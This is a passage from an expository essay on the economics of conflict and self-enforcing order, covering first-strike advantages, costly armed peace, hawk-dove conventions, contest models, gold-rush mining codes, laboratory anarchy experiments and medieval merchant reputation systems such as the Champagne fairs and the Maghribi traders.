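Fearon describes two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than face each other in a gunfight. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back. They could agree to leave each other alone, but without a sheriff neither can trust the other to keep the agreement. The farmer and his neighbour could keep the peace because anyone who attacked would face years of fighting afterwards. Repetition does not help the gunslingers in this way, because one who is shot dead cannot retaliate.

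An advantage from striking first undermines peace only if it is large enough relative to the costs of fighting. Suppose a prize is worth 1, the odds are even, and war costs each side 0.1, so that both prefer any share for A between 0.4 and 0.6 to war. If striking first raises a side's chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.58, A needs a share above 0.58 − 0.1 = 0.48 to prefer peace to attacking, and B needs A's share to be below 0.42 + 0.1 = 0.52. Any share between 0.48 and 0.52 therefore still keeps the peace. If striking first raises the chance to 0.65, A needs more than 0.55 and B needs A to have less than 0.45, so no division satisfies both. In general, peace is no longer self-enforcing once the difference between A's chances of winning when it attacks and when it is attacked exceeds a + b, the sum of the two sides' costs of fighting.

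Both sides would still prefer an even split to an open war at even odds. For this reason, Powell treats first-strike advantages as another case of shifting power. If A negotiates instead of attacking, it gives B the chance to strike first, and the odds move against A just as they would if B had suddenly become stronger.

He compares drawing lots for an indivisible prize to arbitration in a contract dispute, since the loser of the draw may not accept the result. Two companies would rather accept binding arbitration than pay for a trial, as long as their chances of winning are about the same in both. But if the loser can refuse the result and go to court anyway, arbitration is of little use. Even an agent that enjoys gambling, like the one that wanted to build an enormous happy brain, would do better in a binding lottery with the same odds as a war, because the lottery destroys nothing.

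Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages often cause war by themselves. European leaders in 1914 held extreme views about the benefits of attacking first, but they had lived in peace with the same weapons before July. Fearon thinks it more plausible that such advantages narrow the range of stable agreements, which makes hidden information more dangerous. In 1914 a few mobilisations were enough to commit both sides.

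The kind of advantage the attacker has also matters. If attacking merely takes fewer resources than defending, the range of settlements both sides prefer to war narrows, but there is no commitment problem. If offensive weapons make total victory and total defeat more likely, war becomes riskier for everyone, and states that care mostly about survival may become more careful. *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (2024) argues from a formal model and historical cases that, under certain conditions, a greater offensive advantage can lead to better outcomes, contrary to the usual view that it makes the world more dangerous.

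The remedy is to make a surprise attack less decisive, either through a sheriff who punishes the attacker or through defences that let the victim survive and hit back. Either one narrows the gap between attacking and being attacked. This is harder when one party is much stronger, since a victim that survives the first blow may still be unable to do the attacker much harm.

### When peace costs more than war

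Even in peacetime, a party usually has to guard its share to keep it, which the discussion so far has left out. Chang and Luo find that parties do better to fight when fighting would use up less than the arms needed to keep the peace. This result has an important extension when the parties expect to face each other for years.

Go back to the prize that yields 1 a year, with a discount factor of 0.9, and let the odds be even and never change. To hold them there, each side has to spend 0.15 a year on arms. A war again costs each side 1, once. It also eliminates the loser, so that the winner can stop buying arms from the following year. An even split leaves each side with 0.35 a year, worth 3.5 in total. A war gives each side

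0.5 × 10 − 1 − 0.15 = 3.85.

Both sides do better by fighting. Peace is worth 7 to the two sides combined and war is worth 7.7, so no other division of the peace can give both sides as much as fighting does.

Whether the two sides fight depends on how much they value the future. With a discount factor of 0.8, peace is worth 0.35 × 5 = 1.75 to each side and war only 2.5 − 1.15 = 1.35, so they keep the peace. War becomes more attractive once the discount factor rises above about 0.87. Patience had the opposite effect on the yearly tribute, which lasted only if the farmer and his neighbour were patient enough. In their case a fight led to more fighting in every later year, whereas here it ends a yearly expense, and each side gains more from ending that expense the more it cares about later years. Agents with long horizons will therefore not necessarily be peaceful.

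The two sides benefit equally only because the odds are even. If A would win with probability 0.9 under the same conditions, it can expect 9 − 1.15 = 7.85 from a war, which is more than peace would leave for both sides together. B can expect a small net loss. War may then waste less than peace overall, but only the stronger side gains.

Powell found this reasoning in a 1953 letter from President Eisenhower to his secretary of state. Eisenhower seems to have believed that the United States could deter the Soviet Union, but he feared that paying for deterrence indefinitely would "drive us to war" or end in some form of dictatorship. In that case, he wrote, the government would have to consider whether it had a duty to start the war at the best available moment. The United States never started that war and went on paying for deterrence for decades.

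The political scientist Andrew Coe developed this idea into a general explanation of war. Coe (2012), in *Economic Origins of War and Peace*, names three ways in which peace can become costly and matches each with a historical case:

- **Arming.** He argues that the United States went to war with Iraq in 2003 because keeping Iraq in check had become more expensive than fighting.
- **Penalties from outsiders.** Foreign governments can punish a country for as long as a certain regime survives, or reward it for a change. Coe blames international sanctions for the civil conflicts inside Iraq after the Gulf War of 1990–91.
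- **Predation.** People produce less when someone else takes the product. Coe thinks the American colonists fought for independence because Britain had begun to live off them and they expected worse to come.

Predation is the case closest to the farmer's. His tribute of 80 sacks wastes nothing only if the harvest stays at 100, and a farmer who keeps a fifth of his crop has little reason to plant the whole field. If the harvest falls to 75 sacks, the tribute wastes 25 sacks every year, while a single fight that ended it for good would waste only 20.

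Coe builds a separate model for each war he studies, fitted to its circumstances. A good fit is therefore weaker evidence than if one model had explained wars it was not designed for. Others have used the mechanism more broadly. Coe mentions that Michael McBride and Stergios Skaperdas applied it to conflict in poor countries in 2007 and tested it in a laboratory experiment in 2009, and that Fearon used it to explain why democracies seldom fight each other.

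If the two sides agreed to spend nothing on arms, each would have 5, which is better than either the armed peace or the war. Coe accepts this point, but he explains that the parties arm because they cannot trust each other's promises or see each other's intentions. The same problems that cause war therefore make peace wasteful. He adds that mistrust can lead to an arms race, sanctions or a regular tribute instead of war, and that the parties fight when they would lose less by fighting than by any of these.

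He concludes that outsiders can leave both sides worse off when they try to prevent a war by making it more costly, as they often do. In the example above, raising the cost of war from 1 to 1.5 for each side would prevent it, because war would then be worth only 3.35 and peace is worth 3.5. But each side would have had 3.85 if the outsiders had stayed away. If they raised the cost only to 1.2, the two sides would still fight and would lose more. These sums count only what the parties themselves value. They leave out bystanders, as well as soldiers whose rulers do not much care whether they die, and including these people would often justify the outsiders' intervention.

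Fearon (2018), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy*, explains how the burden of arms can grow even when neither side doubts the other's intentions. Arms deter an opponent but also use up wealth, so the state that buys them gets less out of peace. War then becomes relatively more attractive to that state, so its opponent needs more arms to deter it, which lowers the value of peace for the opponent too. This differs from the usual account of arms races, in which peaceful states mistake each other for aggressors.

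Limits on arms are the natural remedy, and they do not have to go as far as what Garfinkel and Syropoulos (2021) call unarmed peace. If both sides in the example cut their spending from 0.15 to 0.10 a year, peace is worth 4 to each of them and war 3.9. A cut of one third is enough to make armed peace the better choice, provided both sides keep to the limit. But if A secretly spends another 0.10 this year, and this raises its chance of winning from 0.50 to 0.53, attacking is worth 5.3 − 1.2 = 4.1, which is more than peace. Inspectors would have to detect an advantage of three percentage points before A could use it.

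## How claims to property settle without a government

Many quarrels over land or goods end without a fight, even where there is no court or inspector, because one side backs off. In the 1970s the biologist John Maynard Smith used a simple game to explain why animals often back off. The economist Robert Sugden later used the same reasoning to show how people might come to respect property without a state.

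### Possession as a convention

Biologists call the game hawk-dove. Two herders want the same pasture, which is worth 40 sacks of grain to either of them. Each can fight for it (hawk), or offer to share and run if the other one fights (dove). If both fight, each has an even chance of winning, and the loser suffers injuries as bad as losing 60 sacks. A fight is therefore worth 0.5 × 40 − 0.5 × 60 = −10 to each. The table shows what one herder can expect:

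| | The other fights | The other offers to share |
|---|---|---|
| **He fights** | −10 | 40 |
| **He offers to share** | 0 | 20 |

Unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, neither choice is always better. A herder does best to run if the other will fight, and to fight if the other will run. If nothing distinguishes the two herders, the only equilibrium in which they behave alike is for each to fight two thirds of the time. They then fight each other in four out of nine encounters, and each gets less than 7 sacks on average.

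They do much better if whoever reached the pasture first fights for it and the latecomer gives way. If each arrives first half the time, each gets 20 sacks on average and nobody is hurt. The rule is also self-enforcing. A latecomer who breaks it can expect −10 instead of 0, because the possessor will fight. A possessor who offers to share gets 20 instead of 40.

The opposite rule, that the latecomer takes the pasture, would be just as self-enforcing in this game. Sugden argues that the rule favouring the current holder prevails because conventions spread when people can easily recognise them, and it is usually obvious who already holds a thing. A rule that favoured latecomers would also give nobody a reason to plant or build.

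The possession rule weakens when one herder is much stronger. A latecomer who wins with probability p expects 40p − 60(1 − p) sacks from attacking, which is positive when p is above 0.6. At p = 0.7, he expects to gain 10 sacks from a fight and the possessor expects to lose 30, so the possessor does better to leave. The stronger herder then gets the pasture without a fight, and strength has replaced possession as the rule. If losing were as bad as losing 360 sacks instead of 60, the latecomer would attack only if p were above 0.9. Possession can therefore protect a weaker party, but only if losing a fight would be bad enough for the stronger one.

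### Dividing effort between producing and fighting

The hawk-dove model takes each side's strength as given. The economists Jack Hirshleifer and Stergios Skaperdas built models in which each side chooses how strong to be, and becoming stronger means producing less. These models center on the contest function, a formula that turns fighting effort into a share of the prize or a chance of winning it. *Economics of Conflict*, an overview of this research, compares its role to that of the production function in ordinary economics. In the simplest version, which *The theory of contests* also uses, each side's share of the prize equals its share of the total effort.

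Heley (2022), in *The Paradox of Power*, sets out the equations of Hirshleifer's model. Each side divides its resources between production and fighting, everything the two produce goes into a common pool, and the contest function divides the pool. Let A have 70 units of resources and B 30, and let each unit that goes into production yield one unit of output. If A spends F on fighting and B spends G, A receives

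F/(F + G) × (100 − F − G) = 100F/(F + G) − F.

One more unit of fighting takes one unit from A and brings it 100G/(F + G)². A therefore keeps adding to F until 100G = (F + G)². By the same reasoning, B keeps adding to G until 100F = (F + G)². Both conditions hold only if F = G = 25. Each side puts 25 units into fighting, they produce 50 between them, and each ends up with 25.

If each side could keep what it can produce, A would have 70 units and B would have 30. Compared with that, A loses 45 units and B loses 5, so both would prefer secure property. But under this formula, a side that puts nothing into fighting loses everything to an opponent that puts in anything at all, so neither can safely disarm first. Repeated dealings may help with that. The two sides could lose the same 50 units in an armed peace, without any battle.

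If A starts with 90 units and B with only 10, B would like to spend 25 on fighting but can spend only 10. A's best reply is to spend 21.6. A produces 68.4 with the rest, of which B gets 21.6 and A keeps 46.8. B has more than doubled what it started with, and A has lost nearly half. Hirshleifer (1991), in *The Paradox of Power*, explains that poorer contenders have reason to put relatively more into fighting, and so often improve their position against richer ones. Here, B gives up only 10 units of its own production to fight for a share of what A produces. *Production Conflict Models* describes a similar pattern among agents who differ in skill, where a less efficient producer may put a larger fraction of its resources into fighting.

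B would therefore reject a peace that left it with its original 10 units. In general, if B starts with r units and r is below 25, it puts everything into fighting and ends up with 10√r − r, which is more than r. A peace that confirms what each side already has will satisfy both only if each has at least a quarter of the total. But when A starts with 90 units and B with 10, any division of the full 100 units that gives B between 21.6 and 53.2 would be better for both sides than fighting. A would therefore gain by handing over 12 units in return for secure title to the other 78.

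In this model, a stable division of property depends on what each side could get by fighting, regardless of who held the property before. This partly supports Barnett, since even an agent with nine tenths of the resources loses heavily when property is insecure. The weaker agent, B, also does better than in the earlier examples, where one side won 99 fights in 100. Those odds were fixed, whereas here A has to give up production to improve its chances. B's success also depends on the assumption that its units fight as effectively as A's.

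### When a small lead is enough

B's advantage depends on how decisive the contest is. Let the shares follow F^k and G^k instead of F and G. At k = 1, a side that fights twice as hard gets twice as much as the other. At k = 2 it gets four times as much, and at k = 3 eight times as much. If A again starts with 90 units and B with 10, B still spends everything it has on fighting, and the results are:

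| Decisiveness (k) | A spends on fighting | A ends with | B ends with | A's total as a multiple of B's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.6 | 46.8 | 21.6 | 2.2 |
| 2 | 22.4 | 56.4 | 11.2 | 5.0 |
| 3 | 20.8 | 62.3 | 6.9 | 9.0 |
| 4 | 19.2 | 65.9 | 4.8 | 13.7 |

Hirshleifer found that the richer side gains ground on the poorer one only when conflict is decisive enough. In this example, A starts with nine times as much as B and improves on that ratio only once k passes a value slightly above 3. B becomes worse off than under secure property once k reaches a value between 2 and 3. At k = 3, B would gladly accept a peace that left it 10 units, but A could push it down to 7.

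A never gets back to 90. Even if k were so large that the slightest lead won everything, A would still have to outspend B's 10 units, leaving it with a little under 80. When the two sides are nearly equal, a more decisive contest wastes more, because each side gains more by outspending the other. For example, when A has 70 and B has 30, raising k from 1 to 2 reduces output from 50 to about 37.

Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith (1998), in *Do the Rich Get Richer and the Poor Poorer?*, tested the model in 24 experiments with 279 people and found support for the paradox. Such experiments can show that poorer players choose to fight harder when the rules let them, but not whether a poor group outside the laboratory can turn its few resources into an effective force.

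### The California gold fields

In 1848 thousands of strangers began digging for gold in California on land that none of them owned. The United States had just taken the territory from Mexico, and in February the American military governor had abolished the Mexican rules for acquiring mines without replacing them. He could hardly have enforced new ones, because his soldiers earned $7 a month and many deserted to look for gold. The economist John Umbeck studied the gold rush to find out what people do when nobody assigns rights to them. In *The California Gold Rush* (Umbeck, 1977), he argues that people create property rights only when a resource becomes valuable enough to justify the effort of negotiating and defending them.

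The timing fits his theory. Gold-bearing land was plentiful in 1848, and a miner who felt crowded could move upstream. Umbeck found no agreement from that year giving one man exclusive rights to a piece of ground. Miners formed teams of two to four to work a cradle, a rocking box that separated gold from dirt. They shared the gold equally, but whoever found a nugget of more than half an ounce before it went into the cradle could keep it. Umbeck suggests that this rule saved them from having to watch each other, since a large nugget was easy to hide.

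In 1849 nearly 40,000 people arrived in San Francisco by boat, and good land became scarce. Miners in one district after another called meetings and voted on rules for individual claims. Umbeck collected nearly 200 of these codes. The miners of Jackass Gulch, for example, limited a claim to 100 feet square and had a jury of five settle disputes. If there was water to work a claim, a miner who left it for five days without a good excuse lost it.

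In *Property in Land and Other Resources* (2012), edited by Cole and Ostrom, the legal historian Andrea McDowell compares a gold miner's claim to a seat in a café more than to a house. A customer can hold his chair for a few minutes by leaving his coat on it, and a miner held his hole by leaving his tools in it. *Real Property, Spontaneous Order, and Norms in the Gold Mines* uses eyewitness accounts to test Sugden's theory. Miners left each other's claims alone because they could reasonably expect the holders to defend them, much as the latecomer in the hawk-dove game expects the possessor to fight. When miners disagreed about the rules, they went to arbitrators and accepted the decisions.

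Umbeck later made a stronger argument, which McDowell summarises. A miner could spend his time digging or fighting for more land, and would stop fighting when the extra land was no longer worth the lost digging. According to Umbeck, the miners predicted how fighting would divide the land and wrote that division into their codes. This is close to the contest model, in which equal fighters end up with equal shares. In one case from his 1977 article that fits the model especially well, the first miners on a river bar had taken large claims, but a crowd of newcomers then outnumbered them, called a meeting and cut every claim to forty feet. The first arrivals could not prevent this, but they got first pick of the new claims.

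McDowell reports several objections. American miners hardly ever fought each other over claims. They also explained their rules differently, saying that small claims gave everyone an equal chance and kept a few capitalists from taking over the diggings. And a man who may be shot can't measure the harm of a fight in lost working hours. The lack of fighting is perhaps the weakest objection, because a credible threat seldom has to be carried out. The miners' own explanation is harder to dismiss, because if they believed in equal chances, they would have voted for equal claims whatever the balance of force.

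The sources disagree about how many miners were armed. Umbeck writes that nearly every miner carried a gun and is surprised that there was so little violence. Lavoie, in *A Court of the People*, claims that few firearms reached the diggings because most miners left theirs in San Francisco to lighten the load.

The claims may not have been secure, either. Clay and Wright (2004), in *Order Without Law?*, describe the gold rush as a race for a small number of rich deposits, in which the codes gave as much attention to the rights of claim-jumpers as to those of claim holders. Claim-jumpers took over claims that the holders had supposedly abandoned, which Clay and Wright, in their chapter for Cole and Ostrom, call the most common way to acquire a claim. Of 52 codes from 1850 to 1852, all limited the size of claims and 42 required the holder to work his claim, but only four defined abandonment.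 The result was chronic insecurity and a great deal of litigation. Miners had found a way to avoid killing each other, but a man who left his claim for a month could not expect to keep it.

The miners' property rules mostly covered people of roughly equal strength who saw each other as members of the same community. American miners used force to expel other ethnic groups, and eight of the 52 codes restricted foreign miners. In 1850 the new state of California began charging foreigners $20 a month for the right to mine. The land was available only because the newcomers ignored the claims of the Native Americans who lived on it.

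McDowell finds the same pattern in gold rushes elsewhere, including some in Africa and Brazil where the miners knew nothing about California. Miners base claims on first possession and use, largely ignore state law, and engage in little violence except between tribes or ethnic groups. This is good evidence that such rules emerge without a government, though she does not know whether they appear in every gold rush. She also describes a real-world counterpart to the paradox of power, in which mining companies often reach agreements with crowds of poor miners because they cannot keep them off their land without armed guards day and night.

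### Anarchy in the laboratory

Historical cases may give too favourable a picture, because a camp that fell apart in its first week would have left few records, but researchers can count the failures in laboratory experiments. In *Exchange, Theft, and the Social Formation of Property*, Kimbrough, Smith and Wilson (2010) let people specialise and trade in an economy where theft was free and went unpunished. Some groups came to respect property anyway. Their members saw what they could gain from trade, persuaded each other to stop stealing, and showed by their behaviour that they meant it. But when the experimenters offered private means of protection, results were worse on average.

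People may also arrive at exchange by way of taking. In *Learning to respect property by refashioning theft into trade*, players in five of six sessions invented a convention of "mutual taking", in which each let the other take what he needed. Software agents based on earlier human behaviour had not predicted this. In *Experimental Tests of the Tolerated Theft and Risk-Reduction Theories of Resource Exchange*, Kaplan, Schniter and colleagues (2018) gave people supplies that rose and fell at different times. Many first tried to take from others, who could resist at a cost to both sides, but over time they shifted to giving in expectation of a return.

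Kimbrough, Smith and Wilson found in *Historical Property Rights, Sociality, and the Emergence of Impersonal Exchange* that groups with a history of unenforced property rights were later less able to specialise and trade over long distances.

The most detailed test of anarchy, *Anarchy, Groups, and Conflict* (Smith, Skarbek and Wilson, 2009), examined the philosopher Robert Nozick's argument that people without a state would form associations to protect themselves, and that one association would eventually absorb the rest. The experiment used 72 students in 12 sessions of six. Each student started with 19 to 29 units, depending on their quiz score, and each unit earned a little money every second. Students could also turn units into offence or defence, which earned nothing. An attacker with o units of offence took a unit from a target with d units of defence with probability o/(o + d), the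 simple contest function again.

All players could talk in a public chat room. In six of the sessions, they could also form groups, pool their weapons and talk privately. Sessions lasted 40 minutes, though the players did not know this in advance. The average player earned $14.50, compared with the roughly $44 they would have earned if everyone had kept the peace throughout.

| | With groups | Without groups |
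|---|---|---|
| Average share of units earning money | 27.7% | 35.1% |
| Lowest and highest session | 13.3% and 51.4% | 11.6% and 88.2% |
| Sessions in which all units were earning at some point | 2 of 6 | 2 of 6 |

Order therefore did not appear in eight of the 12 sessions. The difference between the two averages could easily be chance, but nothing suggests that groups helped. In one session, all six players joined a single group and went on robbing each other at the same rate. In another, without groups, most of the players wanted a pact, but one player who hardly spoke kept it from working.

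When players did make peace, someone had kept urging the others to stop attacking. Someone proposed putting all units into earnings in all six sessions without groups, but in only three of the six sessions with groups. Players who could form groups also said "they" and "them" more often, about ten times a session compared with two. Smith and colleagues suspect that groups made players think in terms of "us versus them" and overlook the problem they all shared.

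The students were anonymous and had only forty minutes, so people who expect to live together for years may do better. But these failures occurred among near equals, since the richest player started with only about one and a half times as much as the poorest.

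## How repeated trade enforces promises

Two merchants who do business every year can each punish a broken promise by refusing to deal with the other in future.

Suppose one merchant brings wool to a yearly market and another brings spices. An honest exchange earns each of them 10 silver marks. A merchant who passes off bad goods on an honest partner earns 25, and the partner loses 20. If both cheat, neither gains anything. This is another prisoner's dilemma. Game theorists call the 25 marks from cheating an honest partner the temptation (T), the 10 each merchant earns from honest exchange the reward (R), and the 0 each gets when both cheat the punishment (P).

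Each merchant now adopts a simple rule: be honest until the other cheats, then cheat in every later year. With a discount factor of δ, staying honest is worth

R + δR + δ²R + … = R / (1 − δ),

while cheating now is worth T + δP / (1 − δ). Honesty does at least as well if

R / (1 − δ) ≥ T + δP / (1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives R ≥ T − δ(T − P), and therefore

δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

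For the two merchants this comes to 15/25, or 0.6, compared with the 10/20, or one half, found earlier for the neighbour who collected tribute. The condition leaves out the victim's loss of 20 marks because a merchant keeps his word to avoid his own losses, however much harm he could do.

The discount factor also depends on how often the two meet. If a mark next year is worth 0.9 today and they meet every four years, the discount factor between meetings is 0.9⁴ = 0.66, and the promise holds. If they meet every five years, it falls to 0.59, which is too low. A chance that one of them will die or stop coming lowers it further. If both know which meeting will be the last, both would cheat at it because they have no later trade to lose. Neither then has a reason to be honest at the meeting before, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier meeting, so the promise fails even at the first.

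### Other equilibria

Permanent cheating is also an equilibrium, however patient the merchants are. If each expects the other to send bad goods every year, neither gains by being the only honest one.

Some equilibria are exploitative. Suppose the wool merchant cheats every fifth year and the spice merchant puts up with it, because both understand that any resistance will end honest trade for good. The wool merchant then averages 13 marks a year and the spice merchant 4, compared with 10 each if both were always honest. At δ = 0.9 the spice merchant still does better to comply. In a year when he is about to lose 20 marks, complying is worth about 27 marks to him in total, because honest years follow, while resisting is worth nothing. Cheating first the year before would earn him 25 marks and nothing afterwards, while complying is worth 34.

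According to the folk theorem, a general result in game theory, sufficiently patient players can sustain almost any arrangement that gives each of them more than he could secure on his own. The tribute of 80 sacks was one such arrangement, but a heavier tribute could also have lasted if it left the farmer even slightly better off than fighting every year. Repetition therefore makes cooperation possible, but it does not guarantee that people will cooperate or that the terms will be fair. Barnett's claim that compromise emerges "relatively robustly" needs a further explanation of why people settle on the better equilibria.

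### Trade among strangers

In a large market, two merchants may never meet twice. Milgrom, North and Weingast (1990), in *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade*, showed that honesty can still survive if each merchant knows how his next partner has behaved. In their model, a merchant who has cheated regains good standing by delivering good wares to his next partner while that partner cheats him.

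The cheat must prefer taking this punishment now to putting it off. If he cheats again, he saves 20 marks now, but at the next deal he loses 20 when he could have earned 10. He therefore accepts the punishment if 30δ is at least 20, which means δ is at least two thirds. Here δ is the discount factor between one deal and the next, whoever the partner is, so a merchant who trades with a different stranger every year can easily meet the condition. His partners have no reason to let him off, because punishing him is profitable and a merchant who fails to do so is punished in turn.

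The trouble is that merchants from distant towns do not know each other's records. If nobody knows anything about his partner's past and no two merchants meet again, the only equilibrium is for everyone to cheat. Milgrom and colleagues add a judge, the "law merchant", who keeps records but has no power to make anyone pay. Each deal then goes as follows:

1. Before trading, each merchant can pay the judge to find out whether his partner has refused to pay damages in the past.
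2. They trade, honestly or not.
3. A merchant can complain to the judge, at his own expense, but only if he consulted him beforehand.
4. If the complaint is true, the judge awards damages.
5. The cheat pays or refuses.
6. The judge records any refusal, and later partners who consult him will not deal honestly with that merchant.

Suppose consulting the judge costs 2 marks, complaining costs 5, and the judge awards damages of 30. The cheat has to sell things in a hurry to pay, so each mark the victim receives costs the cheat 2. The discount factor is 0.9. The easiest way to see whether the system works is to start from the last decision and work backwards.

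- **Does the cheat pay?** Paying costs him 60 marks. Staying in good standing earns him 10 − 2 = 8 marks on every later deal, which is worth 8 × 0.9 / 0.1 = 72 today. So he pays.
- **Does the victim complain?** He spends 5 marks to get 30, so he does.
- **Does anyone cheat?** Cheating brings in an extra 15 marks and then costs 60, so nobody does.
- **Does anyone skip the 2-mark fee?** A merchant who does so cannot complain, and his partner will therefore cheat him.

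With these figures, any award between 7.5 and 36 marks would work. A smaller one would not deter cheating, and a larger one would make the cheat leave for good. Milgrom and colleagues show that the system can withstand much stronger temptations. In one of their cases, cheating earns seven times as much as honest trade and consulting the judge costs a third of the honest profit, yet a discount factor of 0.9 is enough for the system to work.

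A dishonest judge could threaten to report a false debt unless a merchant pays him a bribe. Milgrom and colleagues find an equilibrium in which merchants refuse, because anyone who pays once can expect the same demand every time. A judge who makes the threat then gains nothing and loses his fee. The researchers are less confident about the case in which a merchant who owes damages bribes the judge to hide it, which they call the most difficult problem.

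### The Champagne fairs

If merchants ran such a system, they had general rules and a way to enforce them without a state, which comes close to law. Milgrom and colleagues took their inspiration from the fairs of Champagne, a county in what is now north-eastern France. Six fairs a year rotated among four towns, and for much of the thirteenth century they were the centre of European trade, where merchants exchanged Flemish cloth for spices from Italy. In their account, only merchants in good standing could enter a fair, and judges kept each award below what the merchant paying it stood to gain from future fairs. But Milgrom and colleagues also mention that the fairs imprisoned cheats caught on the spot, so exclusion was not the only sanction.

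*What lessons for economic development can we draw from the Champagne fairs?* (Edwards and Ogilvie, 2011) found that public authorities enforced contracts at the fairs. The counts of Champagne ran four tiers of courts. From the 1170s they also appointed wardens for the fairs, who by the 1260s could fine people, confiscate goods and imprison debtors. Town and church courts competed for the same business. In 1278, for example, a Florentine merchant chose the mayor's court at Provins to record the payment of a debt from the fair.

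The counts took this trouble because the fairs brought them a great deal of money. When a French nobleman robbed some moneychangers on their way to Provins in 1148, the count demanded compensation for them and complained that such things would ruin his fairs. So repeated dealing did encourage honesty at Champagne, but partly by giving a powerful ruler a reason to protect much weaker merchants whom he wanted back next season. The counts also used boycotts. After some Piacenzans kidnapped and robbed other Italian merchants in 1242–43, a later count threatened to bar all Piacenzan merchants from the fairs.

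Other historians doubt that there was a common merchant law. *The Myth of the Customary Law Merchant* (Kadens 2012) argues that the most widespread commercial rules came from contracts and statutes, while custom remained local. Merchants could manage without a Europe-wide law because brokers helped them do business across local differences. In an example from *The Medieval Law Merchant*, also by Kadens, Lübeck law had two rules for how much freight a merchant owed if his goods survived a shipwreck, and the statutes of the Hanseatic League, an alliance of trading towns, had a third. In thirteenth-century England, the phrase "law merchant" mostly meant special court procedures. English lawyers and pamphleteers turned it into a universal law of merchants in the seventeenth century, during a quarrel over which courts had jurisdiction.

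Most historians now share Kadens's view. Dyble (2025), in *The Twentieth-Century Origins of the Medieval Lex Mercatoria Thesis*, writes that archival research has so far found virtually no evidence of a universal customary law, despite at least 120 years of debate. This removes the best-known example of merchants building a legal order without a ruler's backing. It does not refute the mathematics of Milgrom and colleagues, who said that their model did not describe any particular place.

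Even in theory, private judges need not last. Milgrom and colleagues suggest that states eventually replaced them because a state can seize a debtor's property, so merchants no longer need to check their partners' records. On this view, merchants already had a way to enforce promises, and government made enforcement easier.

### The Maghribi traders

A second famous case is that of the Maghribi traders, Jewish merchants with roots in North Africa who did business around the Mediterranean in the eleventh century. Greif (1989) studied them in *Reputation and Coalitions in Medieval Trade*. Many of their letters survived in the Geniza, a storeroom in a Cairo synagogue. A merchant who sent goods overseas needed an agent there to sell them, and the agent could keep part of the money or lie about the price. The law offered only limited help. According to Greif, the traders solved the problem by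 forming a coalition whose members hired agents from among themselves and shared news about their conduct. If an agent cheated one member, no member would employ him again.

*Contract Enforceability and Economic Institutions in Early Trade* (Greif, 1993) presents a model that gives a merchant a reason to boycott a capable agent who has never harmed him. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose an agent could steal 100 dinars in any season instead of earning his wage, and his discount factor is 0.9. In half of all cases the job ends after a season for reasons unrelated to his conduct, but an agent with a good reputation always finds another job at once. How much must a merchant pay to keep him honest?

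| Situation | Lowest wage that keeps the agent honest |
|---|---|
| No boycott: a thief finds a new job next season | 100 dinars |
| Boycott: an agent with a good name | 10 dinars |
| Boycott: a known thief, hired by a merchant who ignores it | 55 dinars |

Without a boycott, the agent's future is the same whether he steals or not, so his wage must match what he could steal. With a boycott, an honest agent expects a wage every season, which is worth ten times one season's wage today, and he would lose all of it if he stole. A known thief has less to lose because nobody else will hire him once his present job ends, so the job is worth only 1 / (1 − 0.45) = 1.8 times the wage. A merchant who ignores the boycott and hires the thief must therefore pay 45 dinars more for an honest season's work, so he joins the boycott because it is cheaper, even if he feels no loyalty to the victim.

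Reason's *Trading on Reputation*, a magazine account of Greif's work, adds that the traders acted as agents for each other. A trader who embezzled someone's money therefore put his own goods at risk, since he too needed people to sell them abroad.

Edwards and Ogilvie, in *Contract Enforcement, Institutions, and Social Capital*, argue that none of Greif's examples shows that a coalition existed. They find that the Maghribi traders went to court to enforce agreements with agents. An earlier version, *Contract Enforcement, Institutions and Social Capital* (2008), points out that the traders also formed business associations with outsiders. Greif disputed their argument in *Contract enforcement and institutions among the Maghribi Traders: Refuting Edwards and Ogilvie*.

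An effective threat of boycott rarely has to be carried out, so few boycotts might appear in the letters even if Greif is right, and few would appear if there had never been a coalition. Lawsuits are equally ambiguous, since a trader can take some disputes to court and rely on his partners' fear for their reputations in the rest. Edwards and Ogilvie accept that some of the traders formed a network of trusted associates, which helped to enforce contracts informally. We can therefore be fairly confident that reputation supported trade among people who knew each other and could also use the courts. It is much more doubtful that the traders formed a closed coalition that managed without courts.

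### Peace between groups

A merchant may know everybody in his own town but be unable to tell one foreigner from another. James Fearon and David Laitin (1996), in *Explaining Interethnic Cooperation*, found two ways separate groups can keep the peace under these conditions. One is fear of escalation. If a member of one group cheats or attacks a member of the other, the victim's whole group retaliates against the offender's whole group, so everyone behaves to avoid a feud. The other is in-group policing, in which the victim's group carries on as before and leaves it to the offender's group to find and punish him.

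Fear of escalation works badly when the groups are unequal, because it may restrain only the weaker one. Suppose 90 merchants from a large town and 10 from a small one trade in randomly matched pairs, with the same payoffs as before and a discount factor of 0.9. A merchant from the large town meets someone from the small town in about one deal out of ten. If a feud ended trade between the towns for good, he would lose about 1 mark a year, worth 9 marks today. Cheating brings him an extra 15 marks, so he cheats. A merchant from the small town would lose about 9 marks a year, worth 81 today, so he stays honest.

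In-group policing can restrain both. The 90 merchants together would lose 810 marks if the feud broke out, so they have good reason to punish a member who risks it for 15 marks. If his own town refuses to trade with him, he loses nine tenths of his business. Policing also handles mistakes better, because a misunderstanding gets one person punished instead of starting a feud. But each group must be able to identify its own offenders and be willing to act against them for the sake of outsiders.

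Some medieval guilds worked partly in this way. Kadens describes Flemish guilds that made their members bring disputes with each other before a judge the guild had elected. The guilds also pressured members to settle disputes with outsiders.

### When one side can do without the other

All these mechanisms depend on the gap between R and P, which is what a party loses each time the other refuses to deal with it. For the wool merchant, R is 10 and P has so far been 0. If he can earn 5 marks a year elsewhere after the trade breaks down, the discount factor he needs to stay honest rises from 0.6 to 15/20 = 0.75. At 8 marks it rises to 15/17 = 0.88. At 10 marks or more, no amount of patience will keep him honest.

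A strong party may have a high P because it has other partners or can make the goods itself. It may also be able to take the goods by force. Trade with bandits, for example, can last only if they would lose something by robbing everyone. Weaker parties can gain leverage by acting together, since a ruler who would hardly notice one merchant's absence may miss a whole guild. But a boycott has little effect on someone who does not want to trade with the boycotters. According to Reason, the Maghribi traders lost their special role when a new ruler barred non-Muslims from trade between Egypt and the Far East. They could ruin a dishonest agent by refusing to hire him, but they had no comparable way to punish the ruler.

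## What stops the strong from taking everything

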